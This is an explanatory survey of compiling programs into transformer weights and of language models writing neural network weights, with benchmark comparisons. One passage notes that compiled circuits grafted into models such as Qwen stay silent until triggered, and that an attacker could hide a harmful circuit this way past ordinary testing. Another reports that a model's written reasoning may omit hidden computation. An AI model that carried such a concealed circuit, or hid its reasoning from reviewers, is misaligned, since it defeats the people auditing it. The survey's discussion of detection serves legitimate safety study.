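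Counting takes an extra step because the attention proportions always add up to 1. To sort 30, 10 and 20, a program can count how many numbers are smaller than each one. Two are smaller than 30, so it belongs at position 2, counting from 0. Tracr makes 30 attend equally to the two smaller numbers and the start marker, so the marker's share is 1/3. If $w$ numbers are smaller, the share is $1/(1+w)$, and the next feed-forward layer recovers $w$ by taking the reciprocal and subtracting 1. A second attention layer moves each number to its place.

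An attention layer generally can't implement some simple instructions directly, such as selecting positions that meet condition A or condition B. Adding the score tables for the two conditions gives 2 where both hold and 1 where only one does. After the scores are multiplied by 100, a position that meets both conditions outweighs a position that meets one by a factor of $e^{100}$, so the position that meets one gets almost no weight. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no other score matrix solves this. A programmer can instead combine the two variables into one before the attention layer, but if each has 50 values, the combined variable needs 2,500 entries.

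### What happens when gradient descent compresses a compiled network

Tracr reserves entries in the residual stream for each variable through every layer, even when only one layer uses them. Lindner and colleagues tried to save space by using gradient descent to train a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer entries, while keeping all the compiled weights fixed. The "x" program then needed 6 entries instead of 14. The compressed network dropped the entries for irrelevant letters and made some of the others overlap.

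The sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers no longer produced the same values. Their outputs had a similarity of about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means identical direction. The compiled network had one entry for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to use a single entry whose size represented the position. The compiler's labels were therefore wrong for the compressed network.

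This is close to the comparison needed to settle whether opacity comes from the search or from the function, since the function and the accuracy barely changed. It suggests that search can make a network harder to read even when a short program exists. But the lack of space may have contributed as much as gradient descent, because the original layout would not have fitted.

### Loops and general-purpose computers

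A Tracr network has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so it cannot repeat a step until a job is finished. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) added loops by compiling programs into transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly.

One of their programs computes parity. Each position starts with its own bit, and the first position is marked as done. At every step, a position whose left-hand neighbour is done combines its bit with the neighbour's running parity and is then marked as done. For the input 1, 0, 1, the second position changes to 1 at the first step and the third changes to 0 at the second. After $N-1$ steps, the last position holds the parity of an $N$-bit input. The same weights work for every length up to the maximum that the programmer sets.

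ALTA also stores rules more compactly. One rule in the parity program sets a position's parity to 1 if the position isn't done, its neighbour is done, the neighbour's parity is 1 and its own parity is 0. A hidden unit can test this by adding up the four conditions and subtracting 3, just as $h_2$ in the switch network detects that both switches are on. Tracr would instead build a table with every combination of values. Such a table needs nearly 12 million rows to recognise 10,000 five-letter words, while ALTA can use one rule per word. Shaw and colleagues also compiled programs for addition and for SCAN, a test of turning commands into sequences of actions.

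We can also compile a computer, rather than a single program, into a network's weights. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, showed how to set the weights of a looped transformer so that it carries out a small set of machine instructions. The input contains the program and its memory. *Loom* describes an eight-layer computer of this kind whose weights are calculated rather than trained.

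The weights of a network compiled to sort contain the sorting method, but the weights of a network compiled to act as a computer contain only the instruction set. Someone could understand every weight in the second network and still not know what it will do until they see the program it is running.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

A compiled network proves that weights for a task exist, but not that gradient descent would find them. AdderBoard directly compares compiled and trained networks in a contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind the looped transformer, started the contest in 2026 after asking two AI coding tools to train such a network. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644.

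Entries must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. They must write the answer one digit at a time, using code that would work for any other transformer, so that the network has to handle the carrying itself. People may set the weights by hand or train them with any general-purpose method. By April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62. Both got every test sum right.

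These figures depend on how the contest counts parameters. It counts each distinct number once, however often the network uses it, and ignores fixed position encodings. The four smallest hand-coded entries all use a position encoding that repeats every 19 tokens, which can line up matching digits without adding to the parameter count. The ten-parameter network therefore has a good deal of information about addition built into it that its parameter count leaves out.

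Papailiopoulos explains the gap by noting that a hand-coded network doesn't have to be one that gradient descent can find. That is probably part of the reason, but the designs also differ, and some hand-coded ones use shortcuts that only make sense for one set of weights. A fairer test would train the ten-parameter design from many random starting points. A failure to train a network is also weak evidence about what it can represent. Several entrants saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters, yet later entrants successfully trained networks less than a tenth of that size.

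The contest also shows that making a network small is different from making it readable. When a network uses one number in several places, changing that number affects several parts of the calculation. A larger network that used each number for only one purpose would be easier to follow.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that the search is the obstacle. It describes a training objective that favours networks with short descriptions. A hand-built network for an algorithmic task scored well on this objective and worked on new inputs, but standard training methods, starting from random weights, failed to find a similar solution.

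The training data can be at fault too. In their work on ALTA, Shaw and colleagues proved that if the training examples never exercise some part of a program, some of the compiled network's weights can change without affecting any prediction on those examples. For instance, if no training sum carries into the last digit, the data don't determine how the network should handle that carry. They also tried training on a record of every intermediate step of the program, which was enough to teach a network the algorithm in some cases but not in others.

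Gradient descent sometimes finds a readable program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reversed compilation by rewriting small trained transformers as RASP programs and removing the parts that made no difference. When a network could handle inputs longer than those it had trained on, the result was often a short program that a person could understand. The tasks were all algorithmic, so this supports the view that readability depends on the complexity of the function as well as the training method.

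### Percepta's interpreter

In March 2026, the AI company Percepta announced the most ambitious compiled computer so far. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a seven-layer transformer that runs WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C programs can be translated into. In its *Field Notes* (2026), Percepta advertises the transformer as running arbitrary C programs for millions of steps.

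The transformer's weights implement an interpreter, which reads a program supplied as input tokens. Each instruction takes at most five tokens. A program to add 3 and 5 contains instructions to store 3, store 5, add them and output the result. The transformer then writes a trace of each step as it executes the program, with 3, 5 and 8 appearing in turn.

A transformer cannot erase earlier tokens, so it reads its memory by looking back through the trace for the value it stored at a given address. Percepta does this with attention heads that represent each address $j$ as a point in the plane, $(2j,\,-j^2)$. To find address $i$, the head multiplies the coordinates by $i$ and 1 and adds them:

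$$2ij-j^2=i^2-(i-j)^2$$

The score is highest when $j=i$. For example, when the head looks for address 3, addresses 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5.

Ordinary attention would calculate this score for every earlier token, so each step would take longer as the trace grew. But the point with the highest score always lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around all the points. Because the points are two-dimensional, a well-known method can search that outline in time proportional to the logarithm of their number, so a million tokens require roughly 20 comparisons instead of a million. For simplicity, Percepta's heads take only the best match, whereas ordinary attention blends all the values. Tzamos writes that blending just the few best matches would still be fast, but that Percepta doesn't yet know whether blending all of them could be fast too.

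Tzamos reports speeds above 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. The system solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes by running a standard solving program.

Percepta probably compiled the weights rather than training them, though the post isn't entirely clear. Tzamos writes that the model "learns" an interpreter, but the next sentence mentions compilation machinery that Percepta built to generate the weights. *Loom*'s comparison table doesn't specify the method. However, Percepta's code page describes the software as compiling programs directly into transformer weights, and @austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, interpreted the claim the same way.

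Tzamos calls this way of running programs transparent because every intermediate step appears in the trace. A person can check any step they choose. But a three-minute run at that speed produces more than five million tokens, so nobody could follow a long calculation from beginning to end. Tzamos also argues that the transformer's answers are guaranteed to be correct if the solving program is. That guarantee also requires the interpreter to be correct, which is a question for formal verification.

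### Grafting circuits into trained models

Percepta's transformer runs programs and does nothing else. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, November 2026) describes how to add compiled circuits to existing language models. The circuits add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits, with a limit on the size of products. Sah put them into IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B without any training.

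Sah gave the circuits their own space by lengthening Granite's residual stream from 2,560 numbers per token to 3,700, and Qwen's from 2,560 to 5,115. The weights between the old entries and the new ones are almost all zero, so the circuit and the language model have little effect on each other.

They still interact through normalisation. Before each layer, these models rescale the whole list of numbers to a standard size, which multiplies the circuit's values by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold. To undo this, the circuit carries a reference value of 1 alongside each number. If rescaling turns 1 and 7 into 0.02 and 0.14, their ratio is still 7.

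The feed-forward layers in these models cannot divide, but each hidden unit can multiply one weighted sum by a smoothed version of another, $\operatorname{SiLU}(s)=s/(1+e^{-s})$. Sah's method builds division out of many such units, using the identity

$$\frac{12}{\pi^2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\operatorname{SiLU}(-e^{u}r)\,(-e^{u}v)\,du=\frac{v}{r}$$

where $r$ is the rescaled reference and $v$ the rescaled number. Each hidden unit computes the product for one value of $u$, and the next set of weights adds the products up. Spacing the values of $u$ 0.55 apart causes an error of less than one part in 100,000.

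Carrying correctly from one column to the next requires a total error below 0.5. Sah proves that the error stays below 0.15 for values up to 81 in 32-bit arithmetic. These models normally run in a 16-bit format called BF16, where the worst-case error is 1.43, so the guarantee covers only the 32-bit version, and the evidence for BF16 is experimental.

In BF16, on 1,200 problems, the circuit produced the right digits 99.17% of the time in Granite and every time in Qwen. Sah also compared the grafts with fine-tuning by gradient descent, scoring the percentage of answers that each model got right:

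| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24.7 | 73.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 42.2 | 61.7 |
| Grafted | 96.7 | 99.7 |

The grafts clearly work, but fine-tuning was a weak baseline. It used 12,800 examples and 400 steps, and it made Qwen worse than before. A stronger fine-tuning run would probably have done much better, since AdderBoard's 62-parameter network learned ten-digit addition perfectly.

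The circuit for Granite has 1.33 million non-zero weights, or 0.036% as many as the original model. Qwen's has 2.39 million, or 0.057%. Billions of other weights still come from gradient descent, and they determine what the model does before and after each calculation. On the 1,200 problems, Granite's circuit was right 99.17% of the time, but the model gave the right whole number without adding a decimal part only 90.75% of the time. This is because the original model resumed generating output after the circuit finished, and it sometimes added more digits.

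An earlier version of the Granite graft had a worse problem. It wrote its answers one digit at a time, although Granite normally groups up to three digits into a token. On 60 math word problems, the model's score fell from 68% to 37%. In 18 of the 19 problems the model newly got wrong, the circuit's arithmetic was correct, but the rest of the model misread the result. Sah fixed this by making the circuit write numbers in Granite's usual format.

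A person could explain every step the grafted model takes to multiply 312 by 45, but not why it wrote down that multiplication.

The grafted circuits add exactly zero to the model's output unless they recognise a calculation in the right form, and they never activated on 11,134 other prompts. Sah warns that an attacker could hide a harmful circuit in the same way, and that ordinary testing could not reliably detect it. An inspector would have to examine the weights for unexpected dimensions, isolated blocks or extreme constants.

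### Compiling a network that nobody understands

The programs described so far were all readable before being compiled. Chawla and Dhiman (*LM²*, 2026) instead compiled a small neural network that writes children's stories. They trained it by gradient descent, then built it into extra layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which passes story requests to the small network.

They designed the story model so that the translation would be exact. Each hidden unit adds up whole numbers and outputs 1 if the sum $z$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units can compute this:

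$$\max(0,\,z-\theta+1)-\max(0,\,z-\theta)$$

If the threshold is 5, a sum of 7 gives 3 − 2 = 1 and a sum of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0. BF16 represents every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly, but not every larger one, so Chawla and Dhiman limited the range of the sums during training.

The compiled version produced exactly the same characters as the original in every test, including runs of 300 characters. It is also much more direct than QwenPU, an earlier system that compiles a processor into a language model and runs a different story model on it as a program. QwenPU uses about 25,000 tokens of internal work per character of story, while LM² uses one. But LM²'s story model performs worse. It needs 1.145 bits per character to encode unseen stories, compared with 0.894 for the model QwenPU runs, and its own stories become inconsistent about their characters within a few sentences.

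The story model has 5.7 million non-zero weights, all whole numbers, and we know exactly what each compiled layer is for. But nobody can explain why the model ranks one word above another, because gradient descent set those numbers. Compiling preserved the function exactly but did not make it any easier to understand.

### The missing programs

A compiler can therefore make a network readable only if somebody already has a readable program. Lindner and colleagues think people will probably never compile a full language model. Part of the difficulty is that RASP and ALTA produce definite answers, while a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A better compiler could fix that, but somebody would still have to write the program, and nobody has written one that can hold an open-ended conversation or describe any photograph.

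People can write programs for parts of these tasks, such as arithmetic or sorting, and grafting shows that such programs can work inside a larger model. But ordinary software already does these jobs well, so a developer could instead let the language model call the program directly.

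## Language models that write the weights of other networks

A language model can write the missing program and work out weights that carry it out. Takehi and colleagues at MIT tried this with GPT-6 Astra in eight experiments published on 2 November 2026. Astra could reason about the weights and, in some experiments, run Python code, but it could not write training loops. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praised the team for releasing every prompt, reply and piece of code, and sorted the experiments into solid measurements, mostly of networks that Astra wrote or changed, and anecdotes, mostly about reading trained networks.

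### Game players written from nothing

MinAtar is a set of simplified Atari games played on a small grid. For three of these games, Astra received the rules and a network of about 20,000 weights, all set to zero. It had to supply the weights in a single reply, without running any code or playing the game. Takehi and colleagues compared the results with networks they had trained by PPO, a standard form of gradient descent that makes well-rewarded moves more likely. These are the average scores over 1,000 games, with 500 million steps of training for PPO:

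| Game | Written by Astra | Trained by PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

According to the MIT post's summary, Astra's networks outplay PPO networks trained for 100 million steps, but the table shows that PPO wins two of the three games when trained for 500 million steps.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to stop a ball from falling past it. Astra's plan was to calculate where the ball would land and move the paddle there. Suppose the ball is three rows above the paddle, in column 4, and moves down one row and right one column at each step. It will land in column 7. If the paddle is in column 5, one ReLU unit can compute max(0, 7 − 5) = 2 as the score for moving right, and another can compute max(0, 5 − 7) = 0 as the score for moving left. The game continues until the ball gets past the paddle, so a rule that rarely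 misses can earn a very large number of points. In Seaquest, a submarine has to shoot enemies, rescue divers and surface for air, and no single calculation covers all of these tasks.

For Go on a 9×9 board, Astra wrote a network of 1.5 million weights using Python. It designed the network to track things that human players watch, such as a group's liberties (the empty points next to it). In one version Astra could not run the network at all before submitting it, and in another it had 50 test runs. Its share of wins depended heavily on those runs:

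| Opponent | No test runs | 50 test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two small PPO networks | 54–55% | 81–84% |
| A PPO network of the same size | 26–43% | 70–79% |

So reasoning alone produced a weak player, and much of its final strength came from testing and revising. Maier adds that the opponents were all the team's own PPO networks, that no player looked ahead, and that Astra wrote only one network for each game and number of test runs. A second attempt could have gone quite differently.

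### The same plan as ordinary code

Maier accepts that Astra can turn a hand-designed algorithm into working weights, but sees no evidence here that it understands weights produced by training. He also points out the lack of an obvious comparison with the same plan written as ordinary code.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* provided that comparison later in the month, on 20 unpublished games. Each language model read a game's source code, with some levels removed, and wrote a player to solve the missing levels. When the models had to set the 57,289 weights of a fixed network, the best model's networks succeeded in 56% of attempts. Python programs by the four strongest models succeeded in 97–100%. When these four models could design their own networks, the networks' success rate rose to 68–90%. Python programs restricted to the same loops and limits as the networks still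 did better, at 91% against 79%.

Gradient descent could improve a network further, which is a potential advantage over a program. But in the fixed network, PPO's first update removed most of the written weights' success, and so did random noise of the same size. When the researchers asked for weights that could withstand noise, two of three models produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise. PPO's first update to those networks was also 10 to 100 times larger, and it still ruined their play. The Python program therefore plays these games better and is easier to read.

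Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a skilled human researcher could have done everything in the MIT post. People have written small networks by hand before, and he compares this work to a language model editing machine code directly, when the sensible way to change a program is to edit the source and recompile it. This is a fair objection to the post's suggestion that Astra goes well beyond what we would expect of humans. It is also encouraging for transparency, because a person who could have written the network can probably check it.

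### Editing 0.016% of a language model

The most publicised experiment edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tends to get stuck repeating itself. Astra's edit reduced the share of answers that hit the length limit on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 93% to 33%, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

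Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing a productive piece of reasoning and a version that went round in circles. It ran them through Qwen, averaged the residual stream over the looping texts and over the productive ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The loop direction $u$ is this difference scaled to length 1.

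Each feed-forward layer in Qwen adds a weighted mix of 3,584 fixed lists of numbers to the residual stream. These lists are the columns $w_j$ of a weight matrix, and some of them point partly along $u$, so they push the model towards looping. Astra changed such columns to

$$w_j-\alpha\,(u\cdot w_j)\,u$$

If a column's component along $u$ is 0.2, setting $\alpha=1$ removes it. Setting $\alpha=6$ changes it to −1.0, so the column now pushes away from looping. The final edit used $\alpha=6$ on 64 columns in each of two layers. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

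This edit is much easier to understand than the model it repairs, since it consists of only one direction and 128 strengths. Astra had tested the loop direction on practice problems, where removing it from every column of the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while removing a random direction raised it to only 12.5%. But the edit doesn't show how Qwen solves equations, and Takehi and colleagues say that it removes an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability. Their control supports this, since Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

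Astra relied on Python programs and on running the model to edit Qwen, although the MIT post calls this kind of editing "native", which suggests that Astra saw the fault by looking at the weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Astra read raw weights only in networks of up to 172,000 weights. In one of these networks, which controlled a simulated car, Astra repaired the controller by changing 3.5% of its weights in a single edit, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 tests instead of none. The Qwen edit took 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to an outage, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*.

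The method was not new either. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's internal values along a chosen direction. The paper also notes that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. It does credit Astra with the idea of using short made-up texts, which gave a much better direction than Qwen's real answers in the paper's tests.

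According to Barry, Astra took 15 minutes to find the direction and about eight hours of trial and error to choose the columns and strengths. Barry replaced the trial and error with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The inequalities required the edit to push looping text away from $u$ by a set amount and to leave productive text nearly unchanged. With Astra's direction, the solver's edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests, and changed an eighth as many weights. With a direction from a simple repetition detector and no language model, it scored 47.8%. The linear program is also more transparent, because anyone can read exactly what it minimises.

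Changing the settings that control how the model picks words might have been simpler still. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) mentions an audit in which different settings recovered much of the performance. More testing didn't reliably produce a better edit. The attempt with 25 test runs reached only 14.1% on MATH-500 and did worse on IFEval than the attempt with 10.

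Other groups have also found that language models can write weights, but with narrow results. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gave language models sixteen examples of a task and asked them to write the task into another model's weights. The edits matched fine-tuning, but stopped working when the prompt was worded differently. *WeightBench* (2026) found that models can write working controllers from scratch, but can't yet patch or compress large language models precisely enough to avoid serious damage elsewhere.

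### Fifty attempts at handwritten digits

Nobody has a short program for recognising handwritten digits, so the task is a better test of what a language model can do with nothing obvious to compile. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 write code to set all 5,994 weights of a small image network. Claude could draw patterns by hand but could not use fitting, regression or search. After each of its 50 attempts, it saw the network's loss and accuracy on 10,000 MNIST training images, and a table of how often the network mistook each digit for each other digit. It never saw the test images.

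Three runs reached 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% accuracy on the test set. This is about what the same network reaches after 50 steps of ordinary training, and far below the 99% that other networks passed years ago.

In the best run, Claude began by drawing shapes into the weights. The first layer detected lines at four angles, and the last layer contained a template for each digit, marking where its strokes should be. This network scored 71%. Feedback from one such first attempt showed that the network had misclassified 271 twos as eights and 266 sixes as fours.

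Claude then added detectors for loops and corners and started to measure the images. It had no access to them, so it could learn about them only by submitting a network and reading the feedback. For example, a network that answers "1" whenever it finds a closed loop and "0" otherwise will have very low accuracy, but the table of its answers shows how many images of each digit contain a loop. Claude used 22 of the 50 attempts for measurements. At attempt 31 it rebuilt the classifier from what it had measured, which brought the accuracy to 89%, and it used the last ten attempts for calibration.

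All three runs used log-odds to turn evidence into weights. If a stroke appears in 60% of fours and 10% of other digits, its weight in favour of "four" is $\log(0.6/0.1)$, or about 1.8. The Hebbian network whose weights compare how often two units are active together uses nearly the same formula.

Counting labelled images and putting the counts into a formula is a form of fitting, even if the model does it through its own notes and runs no fitting routine. The early weights record ideas of what a four looks like, which a person can agree or disagree with, while the later ones record how often something happened in 10,000 images. These later weights still have a definite meaning, but a person has to consult the data to check them. Claude had to give up some of its drawings to get above 83%, which suggests that even a careful author can't write a network that recognises handwriting well from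 ideas alone.

### A language model made mostly of counts

Kim, in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, took counting much further. Google's Gemini 4 Neon designed a program that read 31.8 billion tokens of text and recorded which tokens tend to follow which. The resulting tables take up 7.96 GiB, over 97% of the model's stored bytes, and never change. Gradient descent then trained a transformer with 103 million weights to use the tables.

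At each position, each of eighteen channels produces a short list of next tokens with scores. Five use the last one to five tokens, and others use earlier tokens with gaps, synonyms, associations between concepts, or explicit rules about phrases and facts. Four of the channels draw on the current document instead of the stored counts. The trained network learns how much to rely on each channel at each position.

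The model's perplexity on new text was 46.4, which means its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 46.4 equally likely words. The same network without the tables scored 52.1. Kim estimates that the tables help about as much as making the network 1.5 times larger. Both networks trained on the same 10 billion tokens, but the tables came from a separate and larger body of text, so part of the gain may come from the extra text rather than the method.

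A person can inspect the tables and the program that made them. If a channel proposes "York" after "New", an auditor can look up the entry and count the occurrences in the original text. But the trained network, which selects among the eighteen suggestions or overrides them all, is not open to inspection, so the auditor can see what the channels suggested but not why the network used some suggestions. The 97% therefore measures how much of the model's storage a person can read, and is a poor guide to how much of its behaviour a person can explain.

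Kim first tried writing new facts into the tables, but this failed because the last few tokens before an answer are nearly always the same question template. The final design stores each fact as a separate record that applies only when its subject appears in the recent text and the network's internal state is close to a stored one. After 10,000 additions, the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions correctly and gave the same answer as before to 98.2% of unrelated ones. People can read, correct or delete the subject and answer in a record, but they can't read the stored internal state, which is a list of numbers from the trained network.

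### Checking the plan against the weights

When a language model writes a network, it usually also explains what each part is for. This explanation is the most readable part of its output, but it may not be the actual reason for the weights. Maier counts Astra's explanations among the weaker evidence because they are the model's own account of itself.

In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra the raw numbers of a picture without its dimensions and asked it to use no tools except to read the file. Astra correctly guessed that the picture showed the jack of spades. They conclude that Astra can do a good deal of computation that leaves no visible trace, so its written reasoning may leave out much of how it chose a weight. In Lipton's terms, having Astra write the weights is the least algorithmically transparent alternative to gradient descent. Anyone can rederive a ridge readout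 from the data, but we can only ask Astra again and may get a different network.

An explanation can also get the arithmetic right but misidentify what the parts of a network represent. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of an image network whose output labels he had reordered. Claude grouped the outputs correctly from the numbers, but every pair of classes it named was wrong because it had assumed the familiar order. Claude had not written this network. A model that had written it would know what it meant each part to do, though it could still have made a mistake in carrying out the plan.

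In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks and four language tasks, with instructions to keep the weights understandable. Another agent session then described each finished network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session tested the description by trying to rebuild the network from it alone.

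One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the pair $(A,B)$ with $(|A-B|,\ \min(A,B))$. The pair (12, 8) becomes (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and then (4, 0), so the answer is 4. Two ReLU units can compute $|A-B|$, as in the differencing network for the two switches. A third carries $A$ forward, so the minimum can be computed as $A-\max(0,A-B)$. The network repeats this block of three units 1,000 times.

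All the rebuilt networks for the algorithmic tasks answered every test question correctly, but the agent had already solved the same tasks without a description. The networks' sizes are better evidence that the descriptions did convey the design. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while networks built without the description had 2,043 times as many. On the language tasks, the originals were cruder. The best sentiment classifier, for example, matches 1,515 hand-written word patterns and reverses positive ones that follow a word like "not". Rebuilding these networks lowered accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points.

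The test can show that a description reproduces the measured behaviour, but not that it is complete. If the divisor network had one more unit that made it give a wrong answer for a single pair of numbers, a description that left out that unit would almost certainly pass. There are about a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, so 2,000 random tests would have roughly a 0.2% chance of including that pair.

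Reading the weights would catch it. The smallest accurate networks that Opus 5.5 wrote for these tasks had a median of 166 parameters, so a person could check which part of the plan each parameter belongs to. Any weight that belongs to no part needs an explanation. Reading the weights can also reveal limits in an honestly written network that the tests miss. The divisor network runs 1,000 repetitions, exactly as many as the pair 999 and 1 needs. Given 5,000 and 1, it would stop at (4000, 1), even if its inputs could hold larger numbers. Nobody could check the 1.5 million weights of the Go network by hand.

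In several of these experiments, the language model provided the code that sets the weights, which gives an auditor firmer evidence than an explanation would. Running the code again should produce the same network. Mehta and colleagues also ran it on altered task data and got the same weights, which showed that the code had not fitted them to the examples. The comments in the code still need a separate check. If a comment calls a unit a loop detector, the auditor can give the network a few hundred images of zeros and ones and count how often the unit responds to each digit.

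## Benchmark comparisons with gradient-trained models

The digit network that Claude wrote was much less accurate than ordinary trained networks. Most methods that avoid gradient descent also do worse on some tasks, but the size of the gap varies greatly with the task. Reservoirs can forecast a simulated chaotic system as well as any trained network. On a large set of photographs, though, a leading Hebbian method classified fewer than half as many correctly as backpropagation did with the same network design.

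### Language

The most favourable result for reservoirs comes from Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale*. They trained echo state networks with between 1,024 and 65,536 units on the BabyLM dataset of about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters by the age of 13. For comparison, they trained a transformer with the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and an LSTM, a recurrent network whose trained gates control what information it keeps. They trained every model on a single pass through the text.

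They measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model scores a point when it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing gets 50%. The perplexities below follow from the losses they published:

| Model | Weights (millions) | Perplexity on new text | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo state, 1,024 units | 28 | 152 | 56.2 |
| Echo state, 32,768 units | 45 | 103 | 60.0 |
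| Echo state, 65,536 units | 63 | 109 | 60.5 |
| Transformer | 124 | 122 | 58.7 |
| LSTM | 54 | 62 | 67.8 |

The larger reservoirs beat the transformer despite having about half as many weights, but this transformer was weak. OpenAI's GPT-2, which has the same design but was trained on far more text, scores 82.2% on BLiMP. The LSTM, trained on the same single pass through the same data, easily beat every reservoir.

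Ueda and colleagues trained the readout with AdamW, a widely used form of gradient descent, so no formula set those weights either. The readout makes up most of the model. In the largest network, 59 million of the 63 million weights come from gradient descent and about 4 million are random. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can be trained without sending errors back through its recurrent layer, which is a much weaker claim than training one without gradient descent.

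The choice of loss explains some of this. Language models usually minimise cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the word that came next. Unlike squared error, cross-entropy has no formula for the best weights. The problem is still convex with a plain linear readout, but Ueda and colleagues wrote the readout as the product of two smaller matrices to save space, which makes the problem non-convex.

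In a smaller experiment, transformers predicted text better than reservoirs did. *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model* (Köster and Uchida, 2025) tested how well each model predicted the next character from the previous 32, using 9 million characters of Shakespeare. It matched the models by number of trainable weights, at five sizes from about 15,000 to 155,000. The best transformer's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 5.3 equally likely characters, compared with 7.5 for the best plain reservoir. A third design, in which a small neural network recalculates the readout weights at every step, came close to the transformer at 5.6.

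Köster and Uchida trained all three with Adam, another form of gradient descent. They chose it because of the cross-entropy loss, and because ridge regression has to invert large matrices. The second reason is weak at this scale, since their largest reservoir had 2,600 units and a laptop can solve equations of that size in seconds. They also report that the reservoirs trained and ran much faster than the transformers, but they left out the time spent running the reservoir itself because they assumed optical hardware could do this almost instantly.

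*LLMs Without Deep Neural Networks* (Granville, 2026) claims that a language model fitted in one closed-form step, with no training, gets 96% of next words correct. The model stores four-word sequences from a collection of documents. To continue three words, it compares them with the stored sequences and takes a weighted average of the stored sequences' continuations. The weights fall off as $e^{-\tau K}$, where $K$ measures how different two sequences are. As $\tau$ grows, a stored sequence identical to the query gets all the weight. The model therefore makes no errors on its own training data, and Granville points out that this would be true even if the data were pure noise. As with the extreme learning machine, this perfect fit is no evidence of how well the model predicts new text.

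The 96% refers to sequences outside the training set, but the test was narrow. The documents came from one company, NVIDIA, and contained 5,804 distinct words after stemming, which reduces "compensation" and "compensate" to the same root. They had 66,625 distinct three-word sequences and 74,717 distinct four-word sequences, so three words nearly always determine the fourth. A model that gives one answer for each three-word sequence can get at most 89% of the distinct four-word sequences right, so the 96% must depend on which sequences Granville tested or on counting common ones more than once.

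Granville compares the 96% with 30–55% for standard transformers, but reports no transformer trained on the same documents and credits the difference to specialisation. The method doesn't clearly require less computation either. Without shortcuts, one prediction takes about 350 million operations, compared with roughly 250 million for GPT-2, which chooses among nearly nine times as many tokens. A searchable store of phrases may work well for Granville's stated aim of finding related phrases and giving short structured answers, but it isn't evidence that a formula can produce a general language model. Kim's model, which is made mostly of counts, isn't evidence of that either, because although it handles far more text, it needs a gradient-trained transformer to combine its tables.

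### Images

Random features did badly on CIFAR-10 in O'Shea and Rajendran's tests, but better-designed kernels can do well. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reported 89% accuracy with a kernel based on infinitely wide convolutional networks, whose units detect the same small pattern at every position in an image. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported 91.2% after adding altered copies of the training images to make the set 20 times larger. A well-tuned ResNet-18, an ordinary convolutional network with about 11 million weights, gets 93–95%. So on this dataset a kernel nearly matches gradient descent if its designer builds in knowledge about images. However, an exact solution needs an enormous table of similarities between training images.

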